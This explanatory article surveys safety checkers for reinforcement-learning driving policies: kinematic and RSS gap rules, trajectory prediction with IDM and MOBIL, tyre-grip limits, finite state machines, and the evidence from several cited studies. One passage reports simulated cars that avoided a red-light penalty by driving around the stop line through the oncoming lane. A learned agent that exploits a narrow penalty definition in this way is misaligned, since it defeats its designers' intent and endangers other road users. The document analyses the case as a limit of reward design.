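# Safety Checkers for Reinforcement-Learning Drivers: Kinematic Models, Finite State Machines, Safe Action Sets and Their Performance Cost

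## What a safety checker does in a learned driving system

A safety checker is a module that sits between a learned driving policy and the controls of the car. It checks each action the policy proposes and allows, removes or replaces it. Engineers use checkers with policies trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. With RL, the designer does not have to specify what to do in every traffic situation. But RL optimises the average reward over many drives, and a policy can have an excellent average and still crash occasionally. The checker applies explicit predictions or rules, usually hand-written, to every decision. Some papers call it a safety filter, a shield or a safety layer.

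### One decision on a motorway on-ramp

According to *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a driver entering a highway from a ramp has a few seconds or less to speed up or slow down, without knowing whether the traffic on the main road will make room. In *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Dang and colleagues (2022) simulated such a merge with an 80-metre merging lane, a starting speed of about 25 m/s and five decisions per second. At that speed, the ego vehicle (the one the policy controls) reaches the end of the merging lane in 3.2 seconds, or about sixteen decisions.

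At each of those decisions, a learned rule called the policy, here a neural network, maps a state to an action. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and five vehicles around it. The action is one of five options: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The simulator then moves all the vehicles forward and returns a reward and the next state.

Liu and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted sum of five terms:

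- a collision costs 1, with a weight far above the others;
- speed earns between 0 and 1, depending on where it lies between a minimum and a maximum;
- waiting on the merging lane costs something, so that the car does not sit there for ever;
- following the vehicle ahead by less than 1.2 seconds costs more the closer the car gets;
- each lane change costs 1, to discourage weaving.

At 25 m/s, the 1.2-second threshold corresponds to 30 metres, so a gap of 15 metres gives a headway term of log(15/30), or about −0.69, before weighting. Training aims to find the policy with the highest discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is 0.99. A reward sixteen decisions away still counts for about 85% of its original value, so an action with a small immediate penalty can be the worse choice because of where it leaves the car at the end of the ramp.

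These five options are high-level actions. "Move left" means "change to the lane on the left", and a low-level controller, an ordinary feedback loop, works out the steering and throttle. Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues at Ford use the same division in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), with twelve actions that combine four speed options (maintain, accelerate, brake, brake hard) with three lane options. They separate decisions from actuation because learning both together may take a great deal of training data. Other policies issue the control commands directly. The policy that Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained for *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) picks one of thirteen steering angles and one of seven accelerations every tenth of a second.

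What a checker has to examine depends on how long an action lasts. A lane change takes about five seconds in the simulator of Nageshrao and colleagues, so to judge "change left" the checker has to consider several seconds of motion by the ego vehicle and everyone near it. A steering angle that lasts a tenth of a second is seldom dangerous in itself, so the checker has to establish whether the car will still have a safe way to continue afterwards.

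### From proposed action to executed action

In the system of Liu and colleagues, when the policy on the ramp proposes an action such as "move left", the checker receives it together with the current state. The checker predicts the paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours over a fixed number of steps, using standard formulas for how human drivers follow one another and change lanes. If the ego vehicle comes within a set distance of another vehicle (roughly a vehicle's size) at any step, the checker classifies the action as unsafe. It passes a safe action to the low-level controller unchanged. If the action is unsafe, it compares the other available actions and sends the one that keeps the most room over the predicted steps.

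A checker can also reach a verdict without predicting any paths. Nageshrao and colleagues require that

d − T_min · v > d_min,

where d is the distance to another vehicle, v the speed at which the two are closing, T_min a minimum time to collision and d_min a minimum gap. Take, purely as an illustration, T_min = 2 seconds and d_min = 10 metres. A car 30 metres behind in the target lane that closes at 12 m/s gives 30 − 24 = 6, which fails, so the lane change does not start (or stops halfway, if it has begun). At a closing speed of 8 m/s the result is 14 and the action passes. Ford's researchers keep this rule running after training as well as during it, because noisy perception and the approximation errors of a neural network can lead even a trained policy to an unsafe choice.

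Three types of safety checker recur in the literature, and they differ in how they decide which actions to allow. Checkers with a kinematic model predict motion from position, speed, acceleration and heading, and reject actions whose predicted path comes too near another vehicle. Checkers with a finite state machine have a fixed list of modes, such as "look for a gap" and "change lane", with explicit conditions for moving between them, and allow only actions that fit the current mode. Checkers with a safe action set compute which actions are safe in the current state according to their model, and restrict the policy to those.

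### Why a collision penalty does not exclude collisions

Training alone does not remove collisions, even though the reward on the ramp penalizes them more than anything else. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) gives the standard argument for why. An accident with probability p and penalty r lowers the expected reward by only p times r. When p is tiny, that product can be smaller than the gain from driving boldly.

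In a hypothetical example, a completed merge earns a reward of 1 and an abandoned merge earns 0. A cautious policy completes 95% of its merges and never crashes, while a bold policy completes 99% and crashes once in 10,000 attempts. If the penalty for a crash is 100, the bold policy's extra merges raise its average reward by 0.04 and its crashes reduce it by 0.01, so training favours the bold policy. The penalty must exceed 400 for training to favour the cautious policy.

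Raising the penalty for accidents enough to make them very rare also makes learning harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that to hold the probability of an accident to p, the penalty r must be much larger than 1/p, and they have in mind a p of about one in a billion. The variance of the total reward then grows with pr², which is about 10¹¹ when r is ten billion, while every ordinary drive scores between −1 and 1. The learning algorithm uses sampled drives to estimate which changes to the policy help, and a single crash outweighs everything else in the sample. Most samples contain no crash, because the simulator must run 1/p drives on average to produce one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore put hard constraints outside the learner. The learned part chooses what the car should try to do, and an unlearned planner finds a trajectory that respects the constraints.

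This argument concerns guarantees and does not show that penalty-trained drivers must crash often. According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow, a large 2025 self-play system in which copies of the policy drive among one another, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collision or off-road incidents. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive. The comparison is loose because simulated incidents and crash reports count different things, but it suggests that a penalty plus enough training makes driving safer than the 2016 argument might lead one to expect.

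Other teams have not matched that figure. Sisask and colleagues set out to build a similar system for the city of Tartu, with a much smaller network and a collision penalty that rises with speed. On three test suites in the CARLA simulator, their better policy was involved in fifteen collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian. It was hardly to blame for some of these, such as the three in which another car hit it from behind, but the team still considers its collision and off-road rates too high for real roads. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report that the at-fault collision rate of pure self-play drivers fell from 42.8% with ten training maps to 3.2% with 10,000, and was 3.8% with 50,000.

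The second problem is that a penalty, however large, applies only to the event the designer specified. Sisask and colleagues penalized their cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. They reviewed 110 red-light violations by hand and attributed about 84% to a mismatch between their rule and CARLA's for cars already past the line. In the other 16%, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. A checker with the same definition of a red-light violation would have let those cars through too.

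### Two errors, five measures

A checker can pass an unsafe action or reject a safe one, an error usually called conservatism. A wrong assumption about how hard the car can brake can cause either error. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary queue 60 metres ahead, with a reaction delay of a quarter of a second. It needs about 45 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², but about 84 metres at 4 m/s². A checker that assumes the weaker braking makes the car slow down at once, which is needlessly early on a dry road. If the checker assumes the stronger braking, it lets the car continue for the moment, and the car will crash if the road is wet.

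Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, formally defines the first error as the checker authorising an action when the true state of the world would not have allowed it, or when the evidence was too thin to decide. (Or runs a company, STATE16, and the review appeared under its name, so there may be a commercial interest in the subject.) The second condition is useful because it also counts cases where a checker working from a stale or blocked view passes an action and nothing happens. The definition leaves out safe actions that the checker rejects. These are harder to count than unsafe actions that get through, which may end in a visible collision, because the only way to find out that a rejected action was safe is to rerun the same moment in a simulator with the checker off. Nageshrao and colleagues warn of this error in their own approach, where an envelope of hand-written rules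 may be too conservative and may fit only the situations that its designer thought of.

Studies of checkers mostly report some of these five measures:

- Collision rate is the share of test drives that end in a collision. Some authors count at-fault collisions separately.
- Success rate is the share of drives that reach the goal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, count a drive as a success only if it also involves no collision and no traffic-signal violation.
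- Mean speed is the ego vehicle's average speed.
- Throughput is the number of vehicles that get through a stretch of road in a given time. It picks up delays that a hesitant ego vehicle causes to the traffic behind it.
- Intervention rate is the share of decisions that the checker changes.

None of these measures means much alone. In the heaviest traffic that Liu and colleagues simulated, a policy trained with PPO, a common RL algorithm, had no collisions in testing without a checker, but it averaged 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) on a highway where cars started at 25 m/s. A high intervention rate may point to a poor policy or an overcautious checker, so Or wants evaluations to score the quality of interventions as well as success at the task. The weights in a composite score set an implicit trade-off between measures. The driving score of Hu and colleagues gives success a weight of 0.8 and relative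 speed 0.2, so a loss of five percentage points in success cancels a speed gain of a fifth of the maximum speed.

The sample is also small enough to call for caution. Liu and colleagues tested each method on 30 drives, on a simulated road 480 metres long. If they ran 30 drives at each traffic density, each method covered at most 14.4 km per density. Zero collisions in 30 drives is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one collision in ten drives.

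### "Passive" and "active" safety

In October 2025, Hu and colleagues sorted safety methods for RL drivers into two kinds. Checkers are "passive" because they improve safety through a mechanism outside the policy. In "active" methods, the system estimates its own reliability and triggers a safety check when needed. One of their examples requests help when its confidence in a decision is low, and another follows the learned policy only where it outperforms a rule-based one. The terms are a little unfortunate, since car engineers use "passive safety" for seat belts and airbags and would call anything that prevents a crash active. The two kinds also overlap, because a policy that triggers a check when its confidence is low still needs something to perform the check.

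The same passage makes the stronger claim that checkers depend heavily on expert knowledge and generally gain safety by sacrificing optimal performance. Krasowski and colleagues (2022) support the first part in their survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they note that such methods require expert knowledge of verification. The passage supports the second part with citations but no measurements, and it comes from a literature review that introduces a competing method. The claim about performance needs testing, especially because Liu and colleagues, whom the passage cites for kinematic checkers, report higher mean speeds with their checker than without it.

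The passage cites one system for each family, but the labels are approximate. For state machines it cites *Autonomous Vehicle Cut-In Algorithm for Lane-Merging Scenarios via Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which places the RL policy inside the state machine, so the machine controls when the policy can act. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Driving Policy Design for Autonomous Vehicles on Highways* instead puts a state machine in a layer below the learner, where it sets the conditions for safe transitions. For safe action sets the passage cites *Safe-State Enhancement Method for Autonomous Driving via Direct Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), whose safety module is itself learnable and adjusts the strength of its constraints. Of the three cited systems, only the one by Liu and colleagues is clearly an external module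 that inspects finished proposals.

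## Checkers built on kinematic models

Kinematic models describe a car's motion without the forces that cause it. Some checkers use one to compute the car's stopping distance and compare it with the gap ahead. Others simulate the next second or so of traffic and reject an action if two cars come too close. The stopping-distance approach is simpler, and its best-known rule comes with a proof.

### Stopping distances

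That rule comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its simplest case has two cars in one lane. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car takes a moment to react and is still accelerating in that moment, and then both brake to a standstill. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap between the bumpers is at least

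d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) ]₊

where the subscript plus sign turns a negative result into zero. The terms are:

- v_r ρ, the distance the rear car covers at its current speed v_r during the response time ρ;
- ½ a ρ², the extra distance if it accelerates at its maximum a throughout that time;
- (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min), its braking distance from the higher speed, where b_min is the least braking it must apply;
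- v_f² / (2 b_max), the distance in which the front car stops from speed v_f, where b_max is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds and can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During its response the rear car covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops within 39.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 58 metres. If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance drops to 56.3 metres and the minimum gap to about 30 metres.

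Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b_max is larger than b_min. Once the speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

RSS also defines a "proper response" for when the gap falls below d_min. The rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds, then must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It must not set off from a standstill while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, because every dangerous period begins at a safe distance and the formula covers everything that can happen until the period ends. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the same-direction rule as a theorem about the two cars' differential equations and proves it formally.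 With several neighbours, the checker calculates the permitted acceleration for each and uses the lowest. These limits cannot conflict, because no proper response requires a car to speed up.

The proof depends on the values of the four parameters, and braking is the hardest to set. If the cars are five metres long and everyone keeps a gap of 58 metres at 25 m/s, a lane carries about 1,400 cars an hour, against about 2,600 with gaps of 30 metres. If everybody adopted a pessimistic figure for their own brakes, it would cut the road's capacity by nearly half. The rear driver also cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. If b_max is infinite, the last term vanishes and the gap in the example grows to 97 metres, because this treats every moving car as if it were parked. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, for instance because it has hit something, the proof no longer applies and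 the cars may collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle the values, with different ones for robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, also describes proper responses as potentially "quite harsh" on comfort and fuel consumption.

### Gap rules based on closing speed

Ford's gap rule, d − T_min · v > d_min, comes from *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019). The paper describes its safety rules as similar to those of RSS, but this one needs less information. T_min is 3 seconds, d_min is 15 metres, and the check runs once a second. If the ego vehicle is closing on the car ahead and the rule fails, the checker computes the time to collision. It orders hard braking (4 m/s²) if that time is 2 seconds or less, ordinary braking (2 m/s²) if it is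 between 2 and 3 seconds, and a constant speed if it is longer. For a lane change, the checker applies the rule to the car ahead and to both neighbours in the target lane.

Because v is the closing speed, two cars at equal speed need only 15 metres between them, whether they travel at 5 m/s or 35 m/s. For a car that can brake at only 4 m/s², like Ford's simulated car, RSS requires 58 metres at 25 m/s.

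For example, two cars might be driving at 25 m/s, 16 metres apart, when the front car begins to brake at 4 m/s² just after a decision. One second later the gap is 14 metres and the closing speed is 4 m/s. The gap now violates the rule, but the time to collision (gap divided by closing speed) is 3.5 seconds, so the checker holds the speed. After two seconds the gap is 8 metres, the closing speed is 8 m/s, and the checker orders hard braking. Both cars now slow down at the same rate, so they keep closing at 8 m/s and collide a second later. A trained policy would rarely get into this position, since the reward penalizes a headway below 1.3 seconds (32.5 metres at this speed). But in that case the reward keeps the car safe and the checker contributes little.

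Nageshrao and colleagues trained their policy on a simulated three-lane ring road with up to 30 other cars. Training without the check always resulted in collisions and produced no decent policy, but with the check the policy converged after about 2,000 episodes of up to 200 decisions each. It drove faster than a rule-based car-following controller in light traffic and at about the same speed in dense traffic, where changing lanes gains nothing. The failure without the check seems to reflect the limits of training at the time, since self-play systems such as Gigaflow have since learned to drive with penalties alone, though with far more training.

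As the policy kept learning over 30,000 further episodes, the checker intervened less and less often, but never stopped intervening. The paper offers two possible explanations, neural network errors and "rigid and static safety rules". The second would mean that the checker rejected some safe actions.

Several of the same researchers then tried to detect danger further ahead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) argue that hand-written rules may restrict the car too much and may also miss collisions, because other drivers behave in so many ways. They kept the gap rule and added a recurrent neural network, trained on recorded drives to predict the next several traffic states. When a predicted state violates the gap rule, the algorithm gives the policy a large penalty and stores the state as a bad example.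 The predictions thus affect training through the reward, while the gap rule still determines which actions are replaced.

In 3,000 test runs, the policy with the learned lookahead collided far less often than the policy with the gap rule alone, but it still had some collisions, and had more in denser traffic. Baheri and colleagues conclude that kinematic rules "such as RSS" are not sufficient when other vehicles behave unexpectedly. Their data support this for a rule based on closing speed, but they did not test the RSS distance, which would have kept the cars much further apart and presumably slowed them down.

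### Predicting the paths of all cars

The checker itself can also predict collisions and reject an action when it forecasts one. It simulates the motion of all the cars and tests for overlap at each time step, using one model for the ego vehicle and another for the drivers around it.

For the ego vehicle, the usual choice is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two wheels of each axle into one on the car's centreline and neglects tyre slip, as *Comfort by Construction* (2026) explains. With the rear axle as the reference point, the equations are

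ẋ = v cos ψ
ẏ = v sin ψ
ψ̇ = (v / L) tan δ
v̇ = a

A dot means "rate of change", x and y are the position, ψ is the heading, v the speed, L the distance between the axles, δ the steering angle of the front wheel and a the acceleration. For a car with L = 2.7 metres travelling at 25 m/s, a steering angle of half a degree turns the heading by 4.6 degrees per second and moves the car about a metre sideways in the first second. If the reference point is the centre of gravity, the car moves at a slight angle β to its heading, where tan β = (l_r / L) tan δ and l_r is the distance from the rear axle to the centre of gravity. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) uses this version in a safety filter and describes it as adequate for moderate acceleration.

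The checker does not know what the other drivers will do with their pedals and steering wheels, so it needs a model of their behaviour. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) for car following in 2000. It gives each car the acceleration

a [ 1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)² ], with s* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2 √(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and s* is the desired gap. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance travelled during a time headway T, and a term that grows with the closing speed Δv. The maximum acceleration is a, and b is a comfortable braking rate. The driver accelerates towards v₀ when the road is empty and brakes when the gap to a car ahead becomes too short. With v₀ = 30 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s², a driver at 25 m/s who is 60 m behind a car at 20 m/s wants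 a gap of about 76 m and brakes at 1.6 m/s².

MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane change"), which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, covers lane changes. A driver changes lane if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit, and if the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus the gains and losses of the old and new followers multiplied by a politeness factor, exceeds a threshold. Both conditions use accelerations from a car-following model such as IDM. With the numbers above and a braking limit of 4 m/s², a driver at 20 m/s may move in 60 metres ahead of a car at 25 m/s, which would then brake at 1.6 m/s². At 40 metres it would have to brake at 4.6 m/s², so the driver stays in lane.

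The designer also has to choose how many steps to predict. A car that carries on at speed v for H seconds covers vH metres, and it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop if it brakes at b. The checker therefore needs a horizon of at least v/(2b) seconds to reject "carry on" while the car can still stop behind a stationary obstacle. At 25 m/s, that is 1.6 seconds on a dry road with 8 m/s² of braking and 3.1 seconds with 4 m/s², excluding reaction time. With a shorter horizon, the checker approves each step until the collision is unavoidable. The RSS formula avoids this problem because it accounts for both cars' motion until they stop.

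### The merging experiment of 2022

Liu and colleagues built this kind of checker for their on-ramp, with IDM and MOBIL for the neighbours. They trained and tested it in traffic of 6 to 8, 9 to 12 and 13 to 15 human-driven cars. If the prediction for the policy's action contains an overlap, the checker replaces that action with

a′ = arg max over available actions a of ( min over steps k of d_k )

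where d_k is the spacing at step k. For each alternative, the checker finds the tightest moment of the predicted path and then picks the action whose tightest moment leaves the most room. If slowing down never leaves less than 14 metres and moving left never less than 9, the car slows down. For a lane change, d_k is the distance to the nearest car. For an action that stays in the lane, it is the distance to a car ahead, so someone approaching fast from behind does not count. Nor does the rule require the substitute to pass the overlap test. If every option is bad, the car executes the least bad one.

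The horizons were 3, 7 and 9 steps. If a step is one decision (a fifth of a second), they last 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds. Only the longest would be enough to stop from 25 m/s behind a stationary car, and only with strong brakes. The test results were:

| Horizon | Light traffic: collision rate, speed | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0.17, 25.35 m/s | 0, 24.59 m/s | 0.10, 22.45 m/s |
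| 3 steps | 0, 26.63 m/s | 0.10, 25.75 m/s | 0.07, 23.36 m/s |
| 7 steps | 0, 27.47 m/s | 0, 25.51 m/s | 0, 25.01 m/s |
| 9 steps | 0, 26.33 m/s | 0, 24.99 m/s | 0, 24.50 m/s |

A horizon of 3 steps was too short. With 7 steps there were no collisions, and the car was 4% to 11% faster than without the checker. With 9 steps it was slower than with 7 at all three densities. Liu and colleagues attribute this to conservative driving and add that long horizons also take more computation.

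The collision rates are all multiples of 1/30, up to rounding, which is consistent with 30 drives per density. Having no crashes in 30 drives is still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10%. The rate of 0.17 corresponds to five crashes, and the difference between five crashes and none, with 30 drives each, is borderline evidence. (The table lists these five crashes under light traffic, but the text attributes them to heavy traffic.) Across the three densities, there were eight crashes in 90 drives without the checker and none in 90 with 7 steps. Chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time, so the checker, or something that came with it, probably did reduce collisions.

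The policy with the checker may also have been the only one trained with a curriculum. Liu and colleagues trained their system in light traffic first and carried the learned weights over to medium and heavy traffic. They credit the checker and the curriculum jointly for its learning speed and high driving speed, but do not say whether the policy without a checker was trained the same way. Light traffic offers the cleanest comparison because it comes first in the curriculum. There, the policy with the checker still drove faster, at 27.47 m/s against 25.35 m/s, and had no collisions against five. In heavy traffic, where the speed gain is largest, the curriculum may account for part of the gain. The table also gives only one figure per cell, with no spread over repeated training runs. Results varied widely between learners without a checker. In heavy traffic, another standard algorithm, ACKTR,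 crashed in half of its drives.

The simulated traffic is a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues say that IDM and MOBIL guarantee almost no collisions among the human-driven cars, which only makes sense if the two models also drove the simulated traffic. In that case, the checker predicted the surrounding cars' movements using the same rules that controlled them. This is close to the best case for any predictor, and the experiment does not show how well the checker would work among drivers who follow other rules.

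### Tyre grip

The bicycle model is also inaccurate for the ego vehicle when it corners hard. In the model, the car follows the circle set by its steering angle at any speed, with a lateral acceleration of v² tan δ / L. At 25 m/s, a steering angle of 2 degrees gives 8.1 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, and 5 degrees gives 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach.

*Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the model is valid for lateral accelerations below 0.5 µg, where µ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. When µ is 1, roughly the value for dry asphalt, the limit is 4.9 m/s², which the car in the example reaches at a steering angle of 1.2 degrees. If rain lowers µ to 0.5, the limit halves. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) also found a dividing line at 0.5 g, but for more detailed models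 that include tyre forces.

Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, measured the error on a real car. They drove an instrumented Nissan Leaf through figures of eight, steady curves, U-turns and a roundabout. For every tenth of a second of the recordings, they had three models predict the next five seconds from the measured state. In corners, the kinematic model's position error was about three times that of the two models with tyre forces. One reason is that the kinematic model leaves out understeer, the tendency of a typical car at speed to turn less sharply than its front wheels point.

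These drives reached at most about 16 m/s, but the Leaf's measured mass, axle positions and tyre stiffnesses allow a rough estimate for motorway speeds. For the same steering angle, the textbook formula for steady cornering gives a turning rate that is about 81% of the kinematic model's prediction at 10 m/s and about 41% at 25 m/s.

The effect of a kinematic model's errors depends on the type of action. When a policy proposes "move left", the low-level controller keeps steering until the car is in the left lane, which corrects most of the error as long as the tyres hold. But if the policy outputs steering angles directly, the checker may predict that a swerve will clear an obstacle when the car will actually hit it.

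Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, tested a kinematic checker at the limit of tyre grip on a simulated 3.8-kilometre lap of the Thruxton racing circuit. The checker uses the bicycle model to compute the greatest distance the car could keep from the track edge from then on (a reachable-set calculation). If this distance falls below a safety margin, the checker takes over, brakes as hard as possible and steers towards the centreline. The alternative, SAGE, learns both the safety score and the recovery manoeuvre from camera images and speed. The table shows means and spreads over five training runs.

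| System | Share of lap completed | Adjusted average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 62% ± 39 | 48 km/h ± 31 |
| With bicycle-model checker, margin 3.0 m | 26% ± 11 | 50 km/h ± 3 |
| With bicycle-model checker, margin 4.2 m | 49% ± 42 | 34 km/h ± 26 |
| With learned checker, margin 3.0 m | 80% ± 23 | 53 km/h ± 4 |

At the start of training, the car completed nearly 80% of a lap with the larger-margin bicycle-model checker and little more than 5% without it, although it drove at less than 10 km/h because the checker kept braking hard. The completed share of the lap fell over the course of training. The policy learned to drive faster without triggering the checker, and when the checker did step in, the car was going fast enough that full braking combined with steering made it lose traction and spin. The bicycle model allows the car maximum braking and maximum cornering at the same time,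 but a tyre has to share its grip between the two.

The margin was meant to absorb such errors. The calculation tracks only the rear axle, so three metres of the margin cover the length of the car. The larger setting therefore leaves 1.2 metres for them, which was not enough at racing speed.

The spreads are too wide to claim that the kinematic checker made the trained policy worse. The comparison with SAGE is also slightly uneven, because SAGE's policy also learned from the moments when the checker was in control, and the other policy did not. But the kinematic checker received the car's exact position and heading, while SAGE relied on a camera. SAGE was still not dependable, whereas a conventional controller without learning finished every lap at 45 km/h.

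Later work mostly keeps a simple model and corrects for its errors. According to *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026), planners usually add a constant safety margin large enough for the worst case, which wastes room whenever the car drives gently. The paper proposes a margin that adapts to the expected mismatch between the model and the car. *PCARNN-DCBF* (2025) uses a neural network to learn correction terms for a bicycle model with tyre forces.

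### Late information and drivers who react

A perfect vehicle model does not help if the positions of the other cars are out of date. *Reinforcement Learning with Latent State Inference for Autonomous On-ramp Merging* (Tabrizian, Huang and Wei, 2024) simulates merges onto a five-lane highway, with traffic based on recordings from US Highway 101. The ego vehicle receives information about other cars by radio. The checker predicts one time step ahead, assuming that the other car keeps its speed and the ego vehicle accelerates as proposed. If the two would end up too close, it applies maximum braking. It permits a lane change only if there is enough distance to the cars in front and behind in the new lane.

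The system merged successfully in 99.90% of cases without delay and in 93.84% when the information arrived one second late. Failures therefore rose from 1 to about 62 per 1,000 cases, even though the policy for delayed data also received a list of the actions it had taken since the last observation. These figures are for the complete system, including a network that estimates whether other drivers are aggressive or cooperative, so they do not isolate the checker's effect.

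A designer can account for the delay in the RSS formula by adding it to the response time. Tabrizian and colleagues cite an estimate that losing half of all radio messages delays the information by 0.3 seconds on average. In the example with 4 m/s² of braking, this raises the minimum gap from 58 to 70 metres. A delay of one second raises it to 99 metres, a gap that few drivers would leave in dense traffic.

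Assumptions about neighbouring cars also matter most in dense traffic. If the checker assumes that everyone else keeps their speed, it rejects merges that other drivers would make room for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give this as an example of a rule that is valid but useless, because a car that only takes gaps in which nobody else has to adjust will block traffic in most societies.

A checker that predicts with IDM has the opposite weakness, because it assumes the other driver will yield. IDM has no built-in limit on braking. With the numbers used earlier, if a car travelling at 20 m/s suddenly appears 20 metres ahead of a driver at 25 m/s, IDM predicts that the driver will brake at about 21 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. The predicted paths never touch, so the checker allows the merge. A designer can prevent this by capping the predicted braking at a rate a real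 driver would plausibly use, but the checker will then reject more merges.

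## Checkers built on finite state machines

A merge happens in stages. The driver picks a gap, adjusts speed to reach it, sees whether the car behind makes room, and then moves over. A kinematic checker keeps no record of these stages and has to assume in advance whether the driver behind will yield. A checker with a finite state machine can block the lane change until that driver has slowed down.

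### Modes and guards

A finite state machine is always in exactly one of its modes, which some papers call states or phases. Each transition between modes has a guard, a condition that must hold before the machine takes it. To turn the machine into a checker, the designer gives each mode a list of permitted actions. A simple machine for the on-ramp might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

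| Mode | Permitted actions | Transitions and their guards |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a gap | speed up, slow down, carry on | to "prepare" if the target lane has a gap of at least 40 metres |
| Prepare | speed up, slow down, carry on | to "change lane" if the car is alongside the gap and the driver behind is at least 2 seconds away; back to "look for a gap" if the gap closes |
| Change lane | move left, slow down, carry on | to "merged" once the car is in the new lane; back to "prepare" if the driver behind gets too close before the car crosses the line |

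If the policy proposes "move left" in the "prepare" mode, the checker rejects it, whatever its expected reward. The checker permits that action only after two guards have held, one after the other. In mode q with observation o, the machine permits the actions λ(q, o), and after the car executes action a, the machine moves to mode δ(q, o, a).

Most guards contain a stopping distance or a collision-risk formula, so errors in the kinematic model also affect the state machine. The machine can also keep track of past actions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action three times in a row. Applied to lane changes, this rule needs a machine with three modes, for zero, one and two consecutive lane changes, and the third mode forbids another lane change. A checker that uses only current positions and speeds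 cannot enforce the rule because it has no record of the car's earlier actions.

Designers can also put the stages into the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes overtaking as moving out, passing and moving back, and reports that some studies reward each stage separately. This encourages the right order, but, as with collision penalties, the policy can still skip a stage if doing so gives a higher expected reward.

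### Merging in four phases

The 2022 merging system of Hwang and colleagues at KAIST places a state machine around the policy, with four phases: preparing to select a safe gap, approaching the gap, negotiating with the other drivers, and changing lane. It calculates the risk of colliding with the vehicles around the target gap and changes phase accordingly. In the lane-change phase, a neural network takes over. The team trained it with soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm that adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring.

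*Lane-Merging of autonomous vehicle via finite state machine and policy-based RL*, a 2020 KAIST master's thesis, has nearly the same design as the 2022 paper, which the thesis adviser, Dongsuk Kum, co-wrote. The network learns from its inputs and reward to keep a minimum safety distance, so safety during the manoeuvre depends largely on training unless the calculated risk rises enough for the state machine to leave the phase. To prepare the network for high-risk moments, the thesis used a traffic simulator that produced rare and dangerous situations more often.

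In their abstract, Hwang and colleagues claim a consistently high rate of successful cut-ins "without sacrificing safety". They compare their system with optimised rule-based algorithms and with an RL policy that has no state machine, and report that its advantage in both success and safety is significant as traffic increases, but they give no figures there. The thesis abstract gives a 22% increase in lane-change success over a rule-based method in heavy traffic, but it is unclear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If the rule-based method succeeded in 60% of attempts, the new rate would be about 73% or 82%, respectively.

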